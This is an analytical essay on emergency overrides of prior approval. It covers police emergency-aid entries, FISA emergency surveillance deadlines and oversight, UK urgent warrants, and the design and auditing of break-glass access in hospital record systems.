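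This account conflicts with the Constitutional Accountability Center's history, and the majority did not settle the dispute. Gorsuch also did not address an exception in the modern summary he quoted, which applies when the rescuer knows that the person in danger does not want help. Case had threatened to shoot any police who came, so a strict reading might have kept them out. A rule allowing entry for emergency aid needs to address refusals, especially those that a mental-health crisis may have caused.

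The ruling gives officers limited guidance. The UNC School of Government gives the example of an anonymous caller who reports a drug overdose. Officers find a car in the driveway, nobody answers the door, and nothing else seems wrong. It is unclear from *Case* whether they may enter, because the Court never explained how its test differs from probable cause. Lower courts will have to decide, and an earlier post from the School predicted that in practice they would tend to defer to the police.

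### Pretext and the limits of an entry

Critics worry that police will use a supposed rescue as an excuse to look for evidence of crime. *The Emergency Aid Doctrine and 911 Hang-Ups* (2015) describes a scenario in which someone dials 911 and hangs up. Officers go to the house, get no answer, and enter. They may find a heart attack victim, or sleeping parents and a toddler who has been playing with the phone. They may also find cocaine and make an arrest. The Constitutional Accountability Center argued that a standard below probable cause invites entries whose real purpose is to find such evidence, and since *Brigham City* courts do not consider the officers' purpose.

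Supporters of the objective test can reply that the facts must justify the entry whatever the officer hoped to find. Someone bleeding on the kitchen floor needs help even if the officer wants to make an arrest, and a court that punished the motive would discourage a justified rescue. This argument is convincing when the facts are as plain as they were in Brigham City, but weaker for a silent phone call, because officers can choose which doubtful calls to pursue. A court that reviews one entry at a time cannot tell whether they choose the houses they already wanted to search.

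The other safeguard is a limit on scope. Police may enter because someone may need help, so they may do only what is necessary to find and help that person and to keep themselves safe. Officers looking for a wounded man can check a closet large enough to hold him, but they have no reason to read his mail. Once they have helped him, or learned that nobody is hurt, they need another justification to keep searching. Montana's supreme court made a similar distinction in *Case*, saying that the welfare check had "morphed" into an arrest after the shooting and that an arrest ordinarily requires probable cause.

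This limit still leaves an incentive for pretext. Officers who are lawfully in a room may seize evidence of crime in plain view, so even a brief and proper search for an injured person can produce a drug charge. To remove the incentive, lawmakers could bar prosecutors from using what police find during an aid entry, at least for minor offenses. But prosecutors would then also lose good evidence from honest rescues.

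Courts can also ask whether officers took easy steps to check their fears. In *United States v. Giambro* (2025), summarized by the UNC School of Government, an elderly man told his son that his wife had recently died. The son took him to a hospital, which contacted the police, and officers entered the man's home to check on the wife. They found guns that he could not legally own. A federal appeals court held the entry unlawful, partly because the officers had spoken to neither the man nor his son. An emergency trigger that requires such checks when time allows would make pretext harder and prevent many honest mistakes.

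### Entries that no court examines

These rules matter only if a prosecution or lawsuit brings the entry before a judge, because police do not have to report it to a court. The UNC School of Government lists four recent appeals decisions, one from a prosecution and three from lawsuits. In the lawsuits, police had held a man at gunpoint, let a dog bite an occupant, or entered after mistaking what may have been consensual sex for a beating.

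A lawsuit over a police entry can take years. In October 2017, police in Montgomery County, Maryland, heard that someone had put three children in the trunk of a car. They traced the car to Fareed Hayat, stopped him as he tried to go back inside his house, and entered the front hall to handcuff him. They found that there had been no kidnapping and released him. Hayat was not charged, so he had to sue to challenge the entry. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the officers' actions by two votes to one in *Hayat v. Diaz* in August 2026, nearly nine years after the entry. Most people whom police disturb briefly and then leave alone are unlikely to go to that much trouble.

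This selection can badly mislead courts about how often entries are unlawful. Suppose police make 1,000 entries, 100 of which lead to criminal charges, and they lacked proper grounds in 5 of those 100 and in 135 of the other 900. If every defendant challenges the entry and nobody else sues, judges will find that 5% of the entries before them were unlawful, while the true figure for all entries is 14%. The courts' figure could also be too high, if defense lawyers challenge only the most doubtful entries. Nobody can tell which is happening without information about the entries that don't lead to charges.

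There appears to be no national count of warrantless home entries in the United States, in total or by legal ground. The closest figures are much broader. *The Emergency Aid Doctrine and 911 Hang-Ups* reports nearly 240 million emergency calls a year, of which almost 80 million are hang-ups or accidental calls that convey no information, but it does not give the number that lead police to enter a home. Sotomayor's figure of 178 deaths counts only fatal shootings. Researchers therefore cannot calculate an override rate or a meaningful refusal rate for police entry.

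Lawmakers could fix much of this without changing the standard for emergency entry by requiring officers to file a short report after every entry without a warrant or consent. The report would state the legal ground for the entry, the facts the officers knew beforehand and what they found. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could pass laws on when and how federal officers use the emergency-aid exception, and a reporting duty would be a modest example. States would have to act for their own police, who handle most emergency calls. Even if judges didn't read every report, an auditor could examine a random sample, including entries where officers found nothing.

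## Setting a deadline for court approval of emergency surveillance

Police do not have to report an emergency entry to a court, but officials who begin emergency surveillance under FISA must apply for a court order within seven days. A short deadline limits how long the government can listen without a court's approval, but a longer one gives its lawyers more time to prepare an accurate application. Congress has lengthened the deadline twice, from 24 hours to 72 hours and then to seven days.

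### Steps in an emergency authorization

The procedure is in section 105(e) of FISA (50 U.S.C. 1805(e)). The Attorney General, or one of the two other officials who may act in that role, first makes two findings.

The first finding is that the government needs surveillance to obtain foreign intelligence before it could get a court order "with due diligence". This finding concerns timing and does not require that anyone be in danger. A meeting between two spies tomorrow morning could qualify if the court could not act by then. The U.S. Congress defined foreign intelligence to include information about attacks, espionage, terrorism, national defense and foreign affairs, and in 2024 it added the international trade in opioids, cocaine and other drugs that cause overdose deaths. Because the emergency procedure uses the same definition, it now also covers some drug investigations.

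The second finding is that the facts needed for a court order already exist. Officials need probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each phone line or other facility to be monitored. They may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech. In an emergency, officials must still meet these requirements but can act before a judge approves, just as police who fear that someone will destroy evidence can search without a warrant but still need probable cause.

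When officials authorize emergency surveillance, they must inform a FISC judge. The judge cannot block it at that point but knows that an application is due. The FBI gave no court such notice when it used "exigent letters", which cited emergencies, to get phone records from companies.

Surveillance can then begin, under the same minimization procedures that a court order would require. These procedures limit what agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans. The application that follows must include facts known to officials that might help the target's case. This duty matters because the judge hears only from the government.

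Without a court order, the surveillance must end after seven days, or sooner if officials obtain the information they wanted or the judge denies the application. If officials apply on the last afternoon and the judge needs until the next day to decide, they have to stop listening in the meantime. The government can appeal a denial, but it has to stop the surveillance first.

If no court order approves the surveillance, the results cannot be used as evidence at trial or in any other official proceeding. Outside such proceedings, the limits cover only information about Americans, which officials may use if the person consents or, under the exception for threats to life, if the Attorney General approves. The Attorney General must also assess compliance with these limits, even though the court may have refused to approve the Attorney General's own decision.

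A separate provision of FISA calls for notifying Americans named in an application if the court issues no order. A judge can postpone the notice for up to 90 days if the government shows good cause, and can then waive it if the government makes a further showing. A person whom the government monitored without sufficient grounds may therefore never find out.

The review also has a gap, because FISA does not require the judge to find that there was an emergency. Before issuing an order, the judge must find that a federal officer made the application with the Attorney General's approval, that there is probable cause, that the minimization procedures are adequate, and that the paperwork is complete. A judge who approves the application has decided that the surveillance is lawful under an order, but not necessarily that officials were right to start without one. Officials who used the procedure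 for convenience could still expect to get their order if the evidence was strong.

The emergency procedure also leaves open whether the application may rely on information the surveillance has already collected. The Attorney General must find sufficient grounds at the start, but the judge may not read about them until a week later, when the intercepted calls may have made a weak suspicion look much stronger. Officials could reduce this problem by sending the court a one-page statement of the known facts on the first day and the full application later.

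In 2015, Congress added a more limited override in section 105(f). It applies when a foreigner whom an agency is lawfully monitoring abroad turns out to be in the United States, where different rules apply. The head of the agency can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours, but only if a lapse would pose a threat of death or serious bodily harm. The agency must promptly notify the Attorney General and request an emergency authorization as soon as practicable. If the Attorney General declines, or no court order follows, the agency may not keep what it gathered in those 72 hours, with an exception for threats to life. Section 105(e) restricts the use of such information but does not similarly ban keeping it.

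Compared with the other provision, section 105(f) lets a lower-ranking official act, but it has a stricter trigger, a shorter period and a harsher consequence of refusal. Those limits seem sensible for a power that an agency head can use before anyone at the Justice Department has looked at the case.

### From 24 hours to seven days

FISA originally gave the government 24 hours to apply for an order after an emergency authorization. Congress later created similar procedures for physical searches and for pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials but not the conversation. The Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006* traces most of the changes in the table. The final row comes from the FISA Amendments Act of 2008.

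| Year of law | Electronic surveillance | Physical searches | Pen registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 24 hours | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1994 | 24 hours | 24 hours | Not covered |
| 1998 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 2001 | 72 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| 2008 | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

In 1998 the least intrusive method had the longest deadline, which makes sense because a mistake with that method does less harm. The 2001 law reversed the order, so for almost seven years officials had three days to justify listening to someone's calls but only two to justify recording the phone numbers. Someone setting all three deadlines together probably wouldn't have chosen that arrangement.

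Congress passed the 72-hour rule in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. The next summer, James Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that prepared FISA applications, told a Senate committee that the extra time had let the department make full use of its emergency power and respond quickly to terrorist threats. His testimony suggests that the old deadline had discouraged officials from using the override. That is plausible, since an Attorney General who doubts that lawyers can finish an application in a day has reason not to authorize emergency surveillance.

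The Bush administration proposed the seven-day deadline in 2007, saying officials needed enough time to prepare an accurate application, get approval from senior officials and satisfy the court. Accuracy is a good reason for a longer deadline, particularly in a court that hears only one side. But Congress could also have reduced the time needed for drafting and internal approval by simplifying the application or adding staff.

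A longer deadline can allow more unjustified surveillance. Suppose that officials make 100 emergency authorizations a year and that 5 lack sufficient grounds. If the court refuses those 5 at the deadline, the government will have conducted up to 5 days of unjustified surveillance under a 24-hour deadline, 15 days under a 72-hour deadline and 35 days under a seven-day deadline. The increase could be smaller because officials must apply as soon as practicable, or larger if a longer deadline leads them to authorize more doubtful cases.

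FISA has developed in the opposite direction from police warrants. Faster communication has made it easier to reach a judge since 1978, yet the government now has seven times as long to do so. Congress also made the judges more available in October 2001, when it increased the number on the court from 7 to 11 and required three of them to live within 20 miles of the District of Columbia. Most of the remaining delay probably occurs inside the government.

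### The dispute over speed

In December 2005, the *New York Times* revealed that President George W. Bush had let the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without going to the FISC. Critics asked why the government had not used emergency authorizations, which would have let it begin surveillance and then apply to the court within 72 hours.

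Attorney General Alberto Gonzales replied in a speech the next month that they had misunderstood the procedure. FISA requires the Attorney General to find that the facts support an order before authorizing emergency surveillance. Intelligence officers first had to identify a target and collect the facts. Then NSA lawyers, Justice Department lawyers and the Attorney General, in that order, had to be satisfied that the case met FISA's requirements. Gonzales said that officials approved an emergency authorization only if they knew the court would approve it too, and that this process took time they might not have.

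The text of FISA supports much of this argument. The second finding requires probable cause before surveillance starts, and careful lawyers will want to see most of the case before they advise the Attorney General that probable cause exists. Mandatory review makes them more cautious, which is one of its main benefits, but that caution also delays the start of surveillance.

A longer deadline therefore does little to meet Gonzales's objection, because it only adds time after the Attorney General signs, and the delay he described comes before that. To shorten that delay, Congress would have to accept weaker evidence, let more officials sign, or pay for more lawyers to be on call. In 2006 it slightly expanded the group of officials who can sign, by allowing the Attorney General to designate the assistant attorney general for national security to do so as well.

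One reply from critics was that FISA requires the Attorney General to determine that the facts supporting an order exist, which is different from having a finished application. A lawyer can hear the facts by telephone and form a reasonable judgment, and the written application can follow. If the department insisted on near-complete paperwork before signing, it could change that practice without a new law.

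Critics also pointed out that the administration had not told Congress that FISA was too slow. Congress had amended the law twice in late 2001, partly at the administration's request, and Baker praised the results in his statement the following summer. In the same statement, the department declined to support a senator's proposal to replace probable cause with reasonable suspicion for foreigners in the United States. It had doubts about the proposal's constitutionality and was not sure that the existing standard had caused any difficulty.

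Speed seems to have been only part of the disagreement, even by the administration's own account. General Michael Hayden, who led the NSA when the program began, said in January 2006 that the program's trigger was "quicker and a bit softer" than FISA's. If officials wanted to monitor people for whom they lacked probable cause, a faster emergency procedure would not have helped as long as it still required probable cause.

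The administration had a better argument about volume but emphasized it less. The *New York Times* reported that the program had monitored up to 500 people in the United States at any one time. Each would have needed separate findings by one of a few senior officials and a separate application within three days. An override that requires the Attorney General's personal approval can work for a few cases a week, but it would be hard to use for hundreds of constantly changing targets. Whether the government should have been monitoring so many people without a judge's approval is a separate question for Congress.

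### Section 702 and its separate emergency clause

Congress dealt with the volume problem in the 2008 act by creating Section 702 of FISA. Section 702 lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorize the targeting of foreigners abroad for up to a year. The FISC approves the general rules for choosing targets and handling their communications, but not each target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before, which is too many to review individually.

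In exigent circumstances, section 702 lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence start a collection program before the court rules. They must first determine that important intelligence might otherwise be lost or arrive too late, and that there is no time to get an order. Within seven days, they must send the court the required certification, which describes the program and its rules. This resembles an emergency authorization under section 105(e), but a mistake has much larger consequences because a single determination can cover many thousands of people.

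The clause has probably been unavailable since June 2026. Title VII of FISA, which includes Section 702, was due to expire on April 20. The U.S. Congress extended it to April 30, and on that day extended it again to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Congress then let the law lapse.

Collection under Section 702 has nonetheless continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that an order, authorization or directive already in effect remains valid until it expires, and that the FISC continues to oversee it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, which keeps the program going until March 2027. It also cites a 2008 precedent in which Yahoo refused to comply with a directive issued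 under an earlier law that had lapsed, and the court ordered the company to obey.

These transition rules protect existing authorizations, while the exigent-circumstances clause is meant for new ones. The most natural reading is that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can no longer invoke the clause. In November 2026, some members of Congress were trying to restore the law before a new Congress arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed a renewal without major reforms. They had long sought a warrant requirement.

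The older procedure in section 105(e) is part of Title I and does not expire with Section 702. The Cato Institute (2026) made this point before the lapse to argue that the government would retain other powers. The procedure could replace Section 702 for a few urgent targets, but not for hundreds of thousands, because each would need its own findings and an application within a week.

### How often attorneys general have used the power

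The best public figures on emergency authorizations are more than 20 years old. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2003 that he had approved more than 170 since the September 11 attacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*, other attorneys general had approved 47 in the previous 20 years. Both totals cover electronic surveillance and physical searches.

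The newspaper described Ashcroft's total as more than triple the earlier one, which is true but greatly understates the change in the yearly rate. Ashcroft's 170 came in about 18 months, or roughly 113 a year. The earlier 47 averaged between 2 and 3 a year, so the rate had risen nearly 50-fold.

Several things changed at once, so the figures cannot show how much of the increase was justified. The government was looking for terrorists after an attack that killed almost 3,000 people. The deadline tripled near the start of the period, which made an emergency authorization less risky to sign. Congress had also relaxed a general requirement in October 2001, so officials had to certify only that foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the surveillance rather than "the purpose". More investigations that were partly criminal could then qualify.

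Timothy Edgar of the American Civil Liberties Union called that last increase "startling", and he and others feared that officials were pursuing ordinary criminal cases as national security matters. James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, said the numbers needed further scrutiny. Outsiders could not scrutinize them much further, because the department had to publish only how many FISA applications it made each year and how many the court approved.

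The Justice Department reported 1,228 applications for surveillance and searches in 2002. If emergency authorizations continued at about 113 a year, and each led to one application, they accounted for about 9% of the total, which is high for an exceptional procedure. Their share of new cases was probably higher, because many applications were to renew existing surveillance.

Most later figures are not public. The Attorney General sends Congress a classified report on FISA every six months, and the government has declassified versions for several half-years between 2005 and 2010. They indicate that the court approved every application that followed an emergency authorization or accepted another pleading in its place. Censors removed most of the counts, so readers cannot tell whether the absence of reported refusals covers 10 cases or 200.

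Current public reporting is more detailed on other subjects, but it does not show how many people are targeted under emergency authorizations. FISA requires the Attorney General to publish the number of people targeted by electronic surveillance under "an order or emergency authorization", rounded to the nearest 500. Readers cannot separate the two groups in this combined figure, and because of the rounding, emergency targets could rise from 10 to 110 without changing it. ODNI divides its own count of targets by whether they are Americans, but its report gives no separate figure for emergency authorizations.

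Secrecy is a weak reason for this omission. A foreign spy would learn almost nothing from an annual total, and Ashcroft gave one in open testimony during an active search for terrorists. The U.S. Congress also requires a comparable figure for Section 702 data. When the FBI runs a large batch of searches through that data without the usual advance approval because of an emergency, it must include the number in an annual report, which officials make public after checking it for classified material. The same approach would work for section 105(e).

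### Explaining near-total approval

The court approves nearly every request, possibly because officials choose cases carefully, because the court defers to them, or because officials withdraw weak cases before a judge rules.

Gonzales's account supports the first explanation. If the department signed only when it was sure of the court's approval, a refusal would mean that several layers of lawyers had made a mistake. Careful selection is also easier for the department than for police, because only a few officials can sign, while thousands of officers can decide to enter a home. But Gonzales described this process while defending the administration, so he had an interest in making it sound thorough.

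Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. In 2013, Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told senators that 24.4% of the matters submitted over a three-month period had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. That figure covered FISA matters generally, so it may not apply to emergencies, but it suggests that a court with a high approval rate can still bargain over many applications.

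However, a court can ask many questions and still depend on what the government tells it. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. FISC judges had approved all four applications. The cases were not emergencies, and officials had much more than a week to prepare the applications. An application written under a deadline could easily have similar faults, and a judge who hears only from the government would have little chance of finding them.

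Walton's letters also support the third explanation. In ordinary cases, the government usually gives the court a draft application first. He wrote that officials often change an application, or decide not to submit it, after learning that a judge would not approve it. The statistics on final applications leave these cases out. In the declassified reports on emergency authorizations, "another pleading" may refer to something similar, such as a notice that officials had ended the surveillance and would not seek an order.

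The court's approval rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from applications or from all emergency authorizations. Suppose the Attorney General authorizes surveillance in 100 emergencies. Officials abandon 12 of them within the week and apply for orders in the other 88, and the court approves all 88. The refusal rate for applications is zero, although 12% of the authorizations never received a judge's approval. Some of those 12 may have been proper. The suspect may have left the country, or officials may have learned what they needed in a day. In others, the evidence may have proved too weak. An honest count would have to include the reason officials abandoned each one.

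All three explanations can be true at once, but they would leave different traces in the records.

| Explanation | Requests the Attorney General rejects | Authorizations that end without an order | Independent rereading of approved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful selection | Probably many | Few | Finds few faults |
| Deferential court | Could be many or few | Few | Finds many faults |
| Quiet withdrawal | Could be many or few | Many, often for lack of grounds | Finds few faults |

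The first column is the least reliable. Investigators who know what the Attorney General will accept may not ask in doubtful cases, so few requests would be rejected. The last column would be the most informative. An inspector general could give cleared lawyers a random sample of approved applications and the underlying evidence, and ask whether each application met the standard on the day the Attorney General signed it. The lawyers should also decide whether officials really had no time to get an order first, since the court may never have considered that.

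Two simpler figures would also help. The first is the time between each emergency authorization and the application for court approval. If most applications arrived on the seventh day, that would suggest officials were treating the seven-day limit as the normal period. If most arrived within 72 hours, Congress could shorten the deadline with little disruption. The second is how often judges demanded changes in emergency and ordinary cases. A much lower rate in emergency cases might mean that judges were reluctant to disturb surveillance that had already begun.

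### Urgent warrants in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the deadline applies to the reviewer. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a government minister normally decides whether to issue a warrant to intercept someone's communications, and a Judicial Commissioner, who holds or has held senior judicial office, must approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. In an urgent case, the warrant takes effect without that approval, and a commissioner then has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to decide whether to approve it.

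The person who invokes the emergency power is about as senior as under FISA. A senior official can sign an urgent interception warrant if the minister is unavailable, but the minister must still have personally authorized it. An urgent warrant lasts only until the end of the fifth working day after it was issued, unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval. If the commissioner refuses to approve the original decision, the warrant ends at once and cannot be renewed. The commissioner can also order the destruction of material obtained under the warrant, a power that section 105(e) of FISA does not provide.

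The difference between a limit of three working days and one of seven days depends on the calendar. If a minister issues an urgent warrant on a Monday, the commissioner has until the end of Thursday. If the minister issues it on a Friday, the limit is the following Wednesday. Before Easter, when Good Friday and Easter Monday are holidays in England, the commissioner has until the end of the next Thursday to review a warrant issued on Thursday, which is about the seven days FISA would allow. Surveillance continues at weekends, so a deadline in hours would protect targets more evenly.

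The British arrangement favors the government because a slow judge does not pose the same risk to it. A US official who applies on the sixth day needs a ruling by the seventh. But the US deadline also encourages officials to apply early, and it ends the surveillance if the court does not rule in time. A designer could combine the two rules by giving the applicant 72 hours to apply and the reviewer a further 48 hours to decide, and ending the surveillance automatically if either missed the deadline.

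British commissioners may be at least as deferential as FISC judges. They review the minister's conclusions about necessity and proportionality by the standards a court uses to review government decisions. This is generally less demanding than deciding the question afresh, although the act also requires commissioners to take enough care to protect privacy. A FISC judge decides independently whether there is probable cause, but largely defers to the government's certification that it is seeking foreign intelligence.

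The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the Judicial Commissioners, must publish an annual report that includes the number of warrants issued, considered or approved. A total for all warrants would have the same weakness as the US figures, because routine cases could hide what happens in urgent ones. It would be more useful to know the number of urgent warrants that ministers issued, the number that commissioners refused, and the number that ministers canceled before a commissioner decided.

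## Building break-glass access in hospitals and computer systems

A court learns about emergency surveillance because officials report it. Break-glass access depends less on self-reporting, because the software that opens a file can also record who opened it, alert a reviewer and close the file again. But software usually can't detect whether there is an emergency, so in most designs users decide, and their decisions are checked later.

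### The override rule

Ordinary access control is a form of prior authorization. An administrator writes rules in advance about who may do what, and the software refuses any request the rules don't allow. Under role-based access control, permissions depend on a person's job, so every nurse on a ward might be able to read its patients' charts. Under attribute-based access control, permissions can also depend on facts that change, such as the time of day. For example, *Controlled BTG* includes a sample rule that lets nurses and physicians change the flow rate on a medical device only for patients in their care.

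That rule could be dangerous if a patient suddenly needs a different dose and the usual staff are elsewhere. A break-glass system therefore adds a second test for requests that fail the first one:

```
if the normal policy allows the request:
    allow it
else if the user asks to override:
    granted = the user's role may override
              and the record or system is in the override set
              and the user accepts the stated obligations
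    log the attempt and alert the reviewer
    if granted: allow the request for a limited time
    otherwise: deny it
else:
    deny it
```

Obligations are conditions of the access, such as requiring the user to give a reason or the system to keep a more detailed log. The system should log refused attempts as well as successful ones, because a refusal may have stopped either someone who was snooping or a doctor who needed the file.

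The override set contains everything that an emergency could justify opening. It should leave out the access rules, since anyone who could change them during an emergency could give themselves permanent access. *Controlled BTG* puts such items in a restricted group that nobody can open during an override, even people who normally can. Its sample code checks only that no emergency session is already running before it starts one. The sample is deliberately simple, and a hospital that adapted it would need to add a check of the user's role.

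Absolute prohibitions are also easy to get wrong. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, turned explicit restrictions in five public access policies into clauses that software would always enforce. They compared the clauses with every request the policies covered. Of the 23 clauses one researcher wrote, 16 would have blocked access that the full policy allowed. Three language models did little better, with 63 faulty clauses out of 109. Clauses were usually faulty because one part of a policy restricted access while another part granted it. These clauses applied to everyday access, where users would soon complain about faults. A faulty clause that applied only during overrides could go unnoticed until an emergency, so designers should test the restricted group beforehand.

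### From optimistic security to formal models

Dean Povey, a computer scientist in Australia, called an early version of this idea "optimistic security". *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes a user who comes to work early to print a proposal before a deadline. The printer settings are wrong, and the system administrator can't be found. A conventional system would not let the user fix the settings.

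Povey divided actions into legitimate ones that the normal rules allow, dangerous ones that the system should always block, and questionable ones, such as repairing the printer settings. An optimistic system allows questionable actions on the assumption that most are honest, and an administrator reverses the bad ones later. Under Povey's rules, the system could allow an action only if there was a known way to reverse it. It also had to record the action and how to reverse it in a log that users could add to but not change.

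Povey's prototype, tudo, ran on a version of the Unix operating system. Before a user changed a file, tudo saved a copy in a protected area so that an administrator could restore it. But Povey pointed out that a user could loosen the permissions on a password file, take advantage of the change and later claim it was an accident. Restoring the permissions would not reveal or undo what the user had done in the meantime.

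Reversal helps even less when the harm comes from reading. The share of harm that later review repairs, r in the earlier comparison of waiting and acting first, may be close to 1 for a changed printer file, but it is close to 0 once someone has read a neighbor's psychiatric notes. Povey suggested health care as a setting for optimistic control because the work is urgent and collaborative, which is a good reason to allow overrides. But hospitals have to protect privacy mainly through deterrence and narrow access.

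Later researchers built the override into the access rules. In a model by Rissanen and colleagues, the system could report that a request was possible with an override and identify someone with the authority to approve it. *How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) added a similar response, "BTG", to the "grant" and "deny" of the standard role-based model. Organizations could then add break-glass access without rewriting their applications. Ferreira's team was introducing the model at a Portuguese healthcare institution, where the law allowed only a restricted group of professionals to see genetic information. Those professionals had asked for an override themselves.

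*Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) adds emergency levels to access control. Each level is a set of rules that allows everything the normal policy allows, and more. For example, a low level might let any user read medical records. Authorized people switch the levels on and off, and the software applies whichever active level allows the request while staying closest to the normal policy. During a major disaster, an organization could activate a level that lets users override the normal policy without confirming each time.

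Emergency levels let a manager decide whether there is an emergency while a doctor decides which file to open. But they can bring back the delay the override was meant to avoid, because a doctor cannot use a level until someone activates it. A hospital would probably want to keep a basic level always active and require a manager's decision only for broader levels.

*Controlled BTG*, published in 2020, replaced overrides of single records with a session covering one patient's records and devices. A clinician breaks the glass once and keeps access until someone declares the emergency over. The designers rejected an automatic time limit because staff might forget about it and lose access during treatment. But staff could also forget to end the session. A time limit with a warning and a one-touch extension would deal with both problems.

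The models also differ in what they do when the system cannot keep a log. Brucker and Petritsch's model would refuse access if the system could not meet every obligation. *Controlled BTG* would grant access but mark the session as "uncontrolled" and require a more thorough audit, which might have to be entirely manual. Povey's tudo ended a session and reversed its changes if the log storage became too full, because a user might otherwise fill the disk to avoid being recorded.

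Hospitals are usually better off granting access when logging fails, because logs are especially likely to fail during a network outage or a disaster, when staff may urgently need records. An auditor has little to examine if the log is missing, but each workstation could keep a temporary log and upload it once the connection returned. Refusing access is safer for a payroll system, where a few hours' delay seldom hurts anyone.

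### Opening a restricted chart

Suppose a well-known politician arrives at a US emergency department with chest pain. The doctor on duty has never treated the politician, so the software shows a warning before it opens the chart. Smith (2009) drafted such a screen in *Break the Glass policies*, during an online discussion among people working on a standard language for access rules. The screen listed circumstances that would justify access, and the user would either select one and certify that it applied, or cancel. It also included a warning that the system would record the certification.

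Choosing a reason from a list is quicker than typing one and makes the reasons easy to count, but a hurried doctor may choose the first item whether or not it fits. Some hospital software requires a second login, which is useful on a shared ward computer because the person at the keyboard may not be the one who logged in.

Override rules vary by hospital. *Controlled BTG* describes those at one of the largest US healthcare groups, where emergency doctors can override the restriction on any type of patient record in the study. Primary care doctors can open most restricted records, but not those of patients at federally funded substance abuse clinics, even with an override. For a VIP such as the politician, a doctor has to break the glass again every seven days.

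Clinicians do not need an override if they are on the patient's care team, have seen the patient in the last 30 days, or have an appointment with the patient in the next 30. These exemptions prevent many unnecessary warnings, but someone who treated a politician last week could also open the politician's chart out of curiosity without seeing a warning.

Once the doctor opens the chart, security or compliance staff can see the access and ask about it. Some organizations check every use. Hixny, a health information exchange in New York, reviews all emergency access requests, according to its *User Audits* page. A reviewer who questions the doctor can compare the stated reason with the patient's arrival time and treatment.

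US law requires health care providers to have a way to get records in an emergency but largely leaves the design to them. The security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) cover hospitals, most clinics and health insurers. These organizations must "establish (and implement as needed) procedures" for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, according to LAMMICO, a medical liability insurer. The University at Buffalo's *Emergency Access Procedure Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* cites this as a required part of the access control standard, in 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii).

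The requirement also covers power failures and broken login systems, so a hospital needs a procedure for when nobody can reach the break-glass button. HIPAA does not require hospitals to put a warning on every sensitive chart. In *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the American Medical Association says hospitals need not restrict all their employees' charts in this way. It recommends letting employees request the restriction, because a universal rule creates extra work for the clinicians who treat them.

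Technical standards are more specific about what to record. HL7, an organization that develops standards for health data, publishes a model of the functions that electronic health record systems should have. *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* (2025), part of a working version of that model, requires the system to audit every successful break-glass access, recording the organization, computer system, network address, event, date and time, and reason.

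It must record the user's identity only "IF known". That exception makes sense for an old device with one shared login, but a reviewer can't question an unidentified user. The requirement also leaves out failed attempts. A hospital that logged only successful overrides would have no record of doctors who tried to open a chart in an emergency and gave up.

### Requiring evidence of an emergency

Most hospital systems accept the user's statement that there is an emergency. In the discussion that Smith took part in, David Chadwick, a researcher who worked on the "BTG" answer, mentioned an alternative that the US Department of Defense had presented. In that model, a component of the system, not the user, judged whether the need justified an override.

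Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, designed something similar for hospitals. Patients normally choose which professionals can see which parts of their records. In an emergency, the system ignores those choices and relies on medical evidence:

1. The clinician logs in, identifies the patient from a biometric such as a fingerprint, and connects devices that measure signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
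2. The software compares the readings with fixed criteria for emergencies such as cardiac arrest or hypoxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen.
3. It looks up which categories of past care are relevant to each emergency it has detected.
4. A separate authority checks the request and issues a signed digital token. The token names the clinician, the patient and the permitted categories, and it expires after a set time.
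5. The record system releases only the episodes of care in those categories, and logs the use of the token.

The third step uses a fixed table of links between emergencies and categories. If S is the set of emergencies detected and E is the set of links, the permitted categories are

L = {l : (s, l) is in E for at least one s in S}.

If a patient has two emergencies, the clinician gets access to the categories for both. If the software detects no emergency, the clinician doesn't get access to any categories.

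Muslim and Grégoire tested the design on artificial records. From a record of 500 items, the system released 110 for trauma and 35 for hypoglycemia (low blood sugar). From a record of 1,000 items, it released 145 and 45. Across six kinds of emergency, it withheld between 78% and 95.5% of the record. This protects privacy much better than a system that opens nearly everything, such as Australia's.

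The test did not measure whether the system withheld anything doctors would have needed. The researchers had labeled the artificial records with the same categories the software used to select them, so relevant items were easy to find. Real records are less tidy. For example, a surgeon treating a crash victim would want to know that the patient takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, but the only mention of it may be in a cardiology visit that nobody labeled as relevant to trauma.

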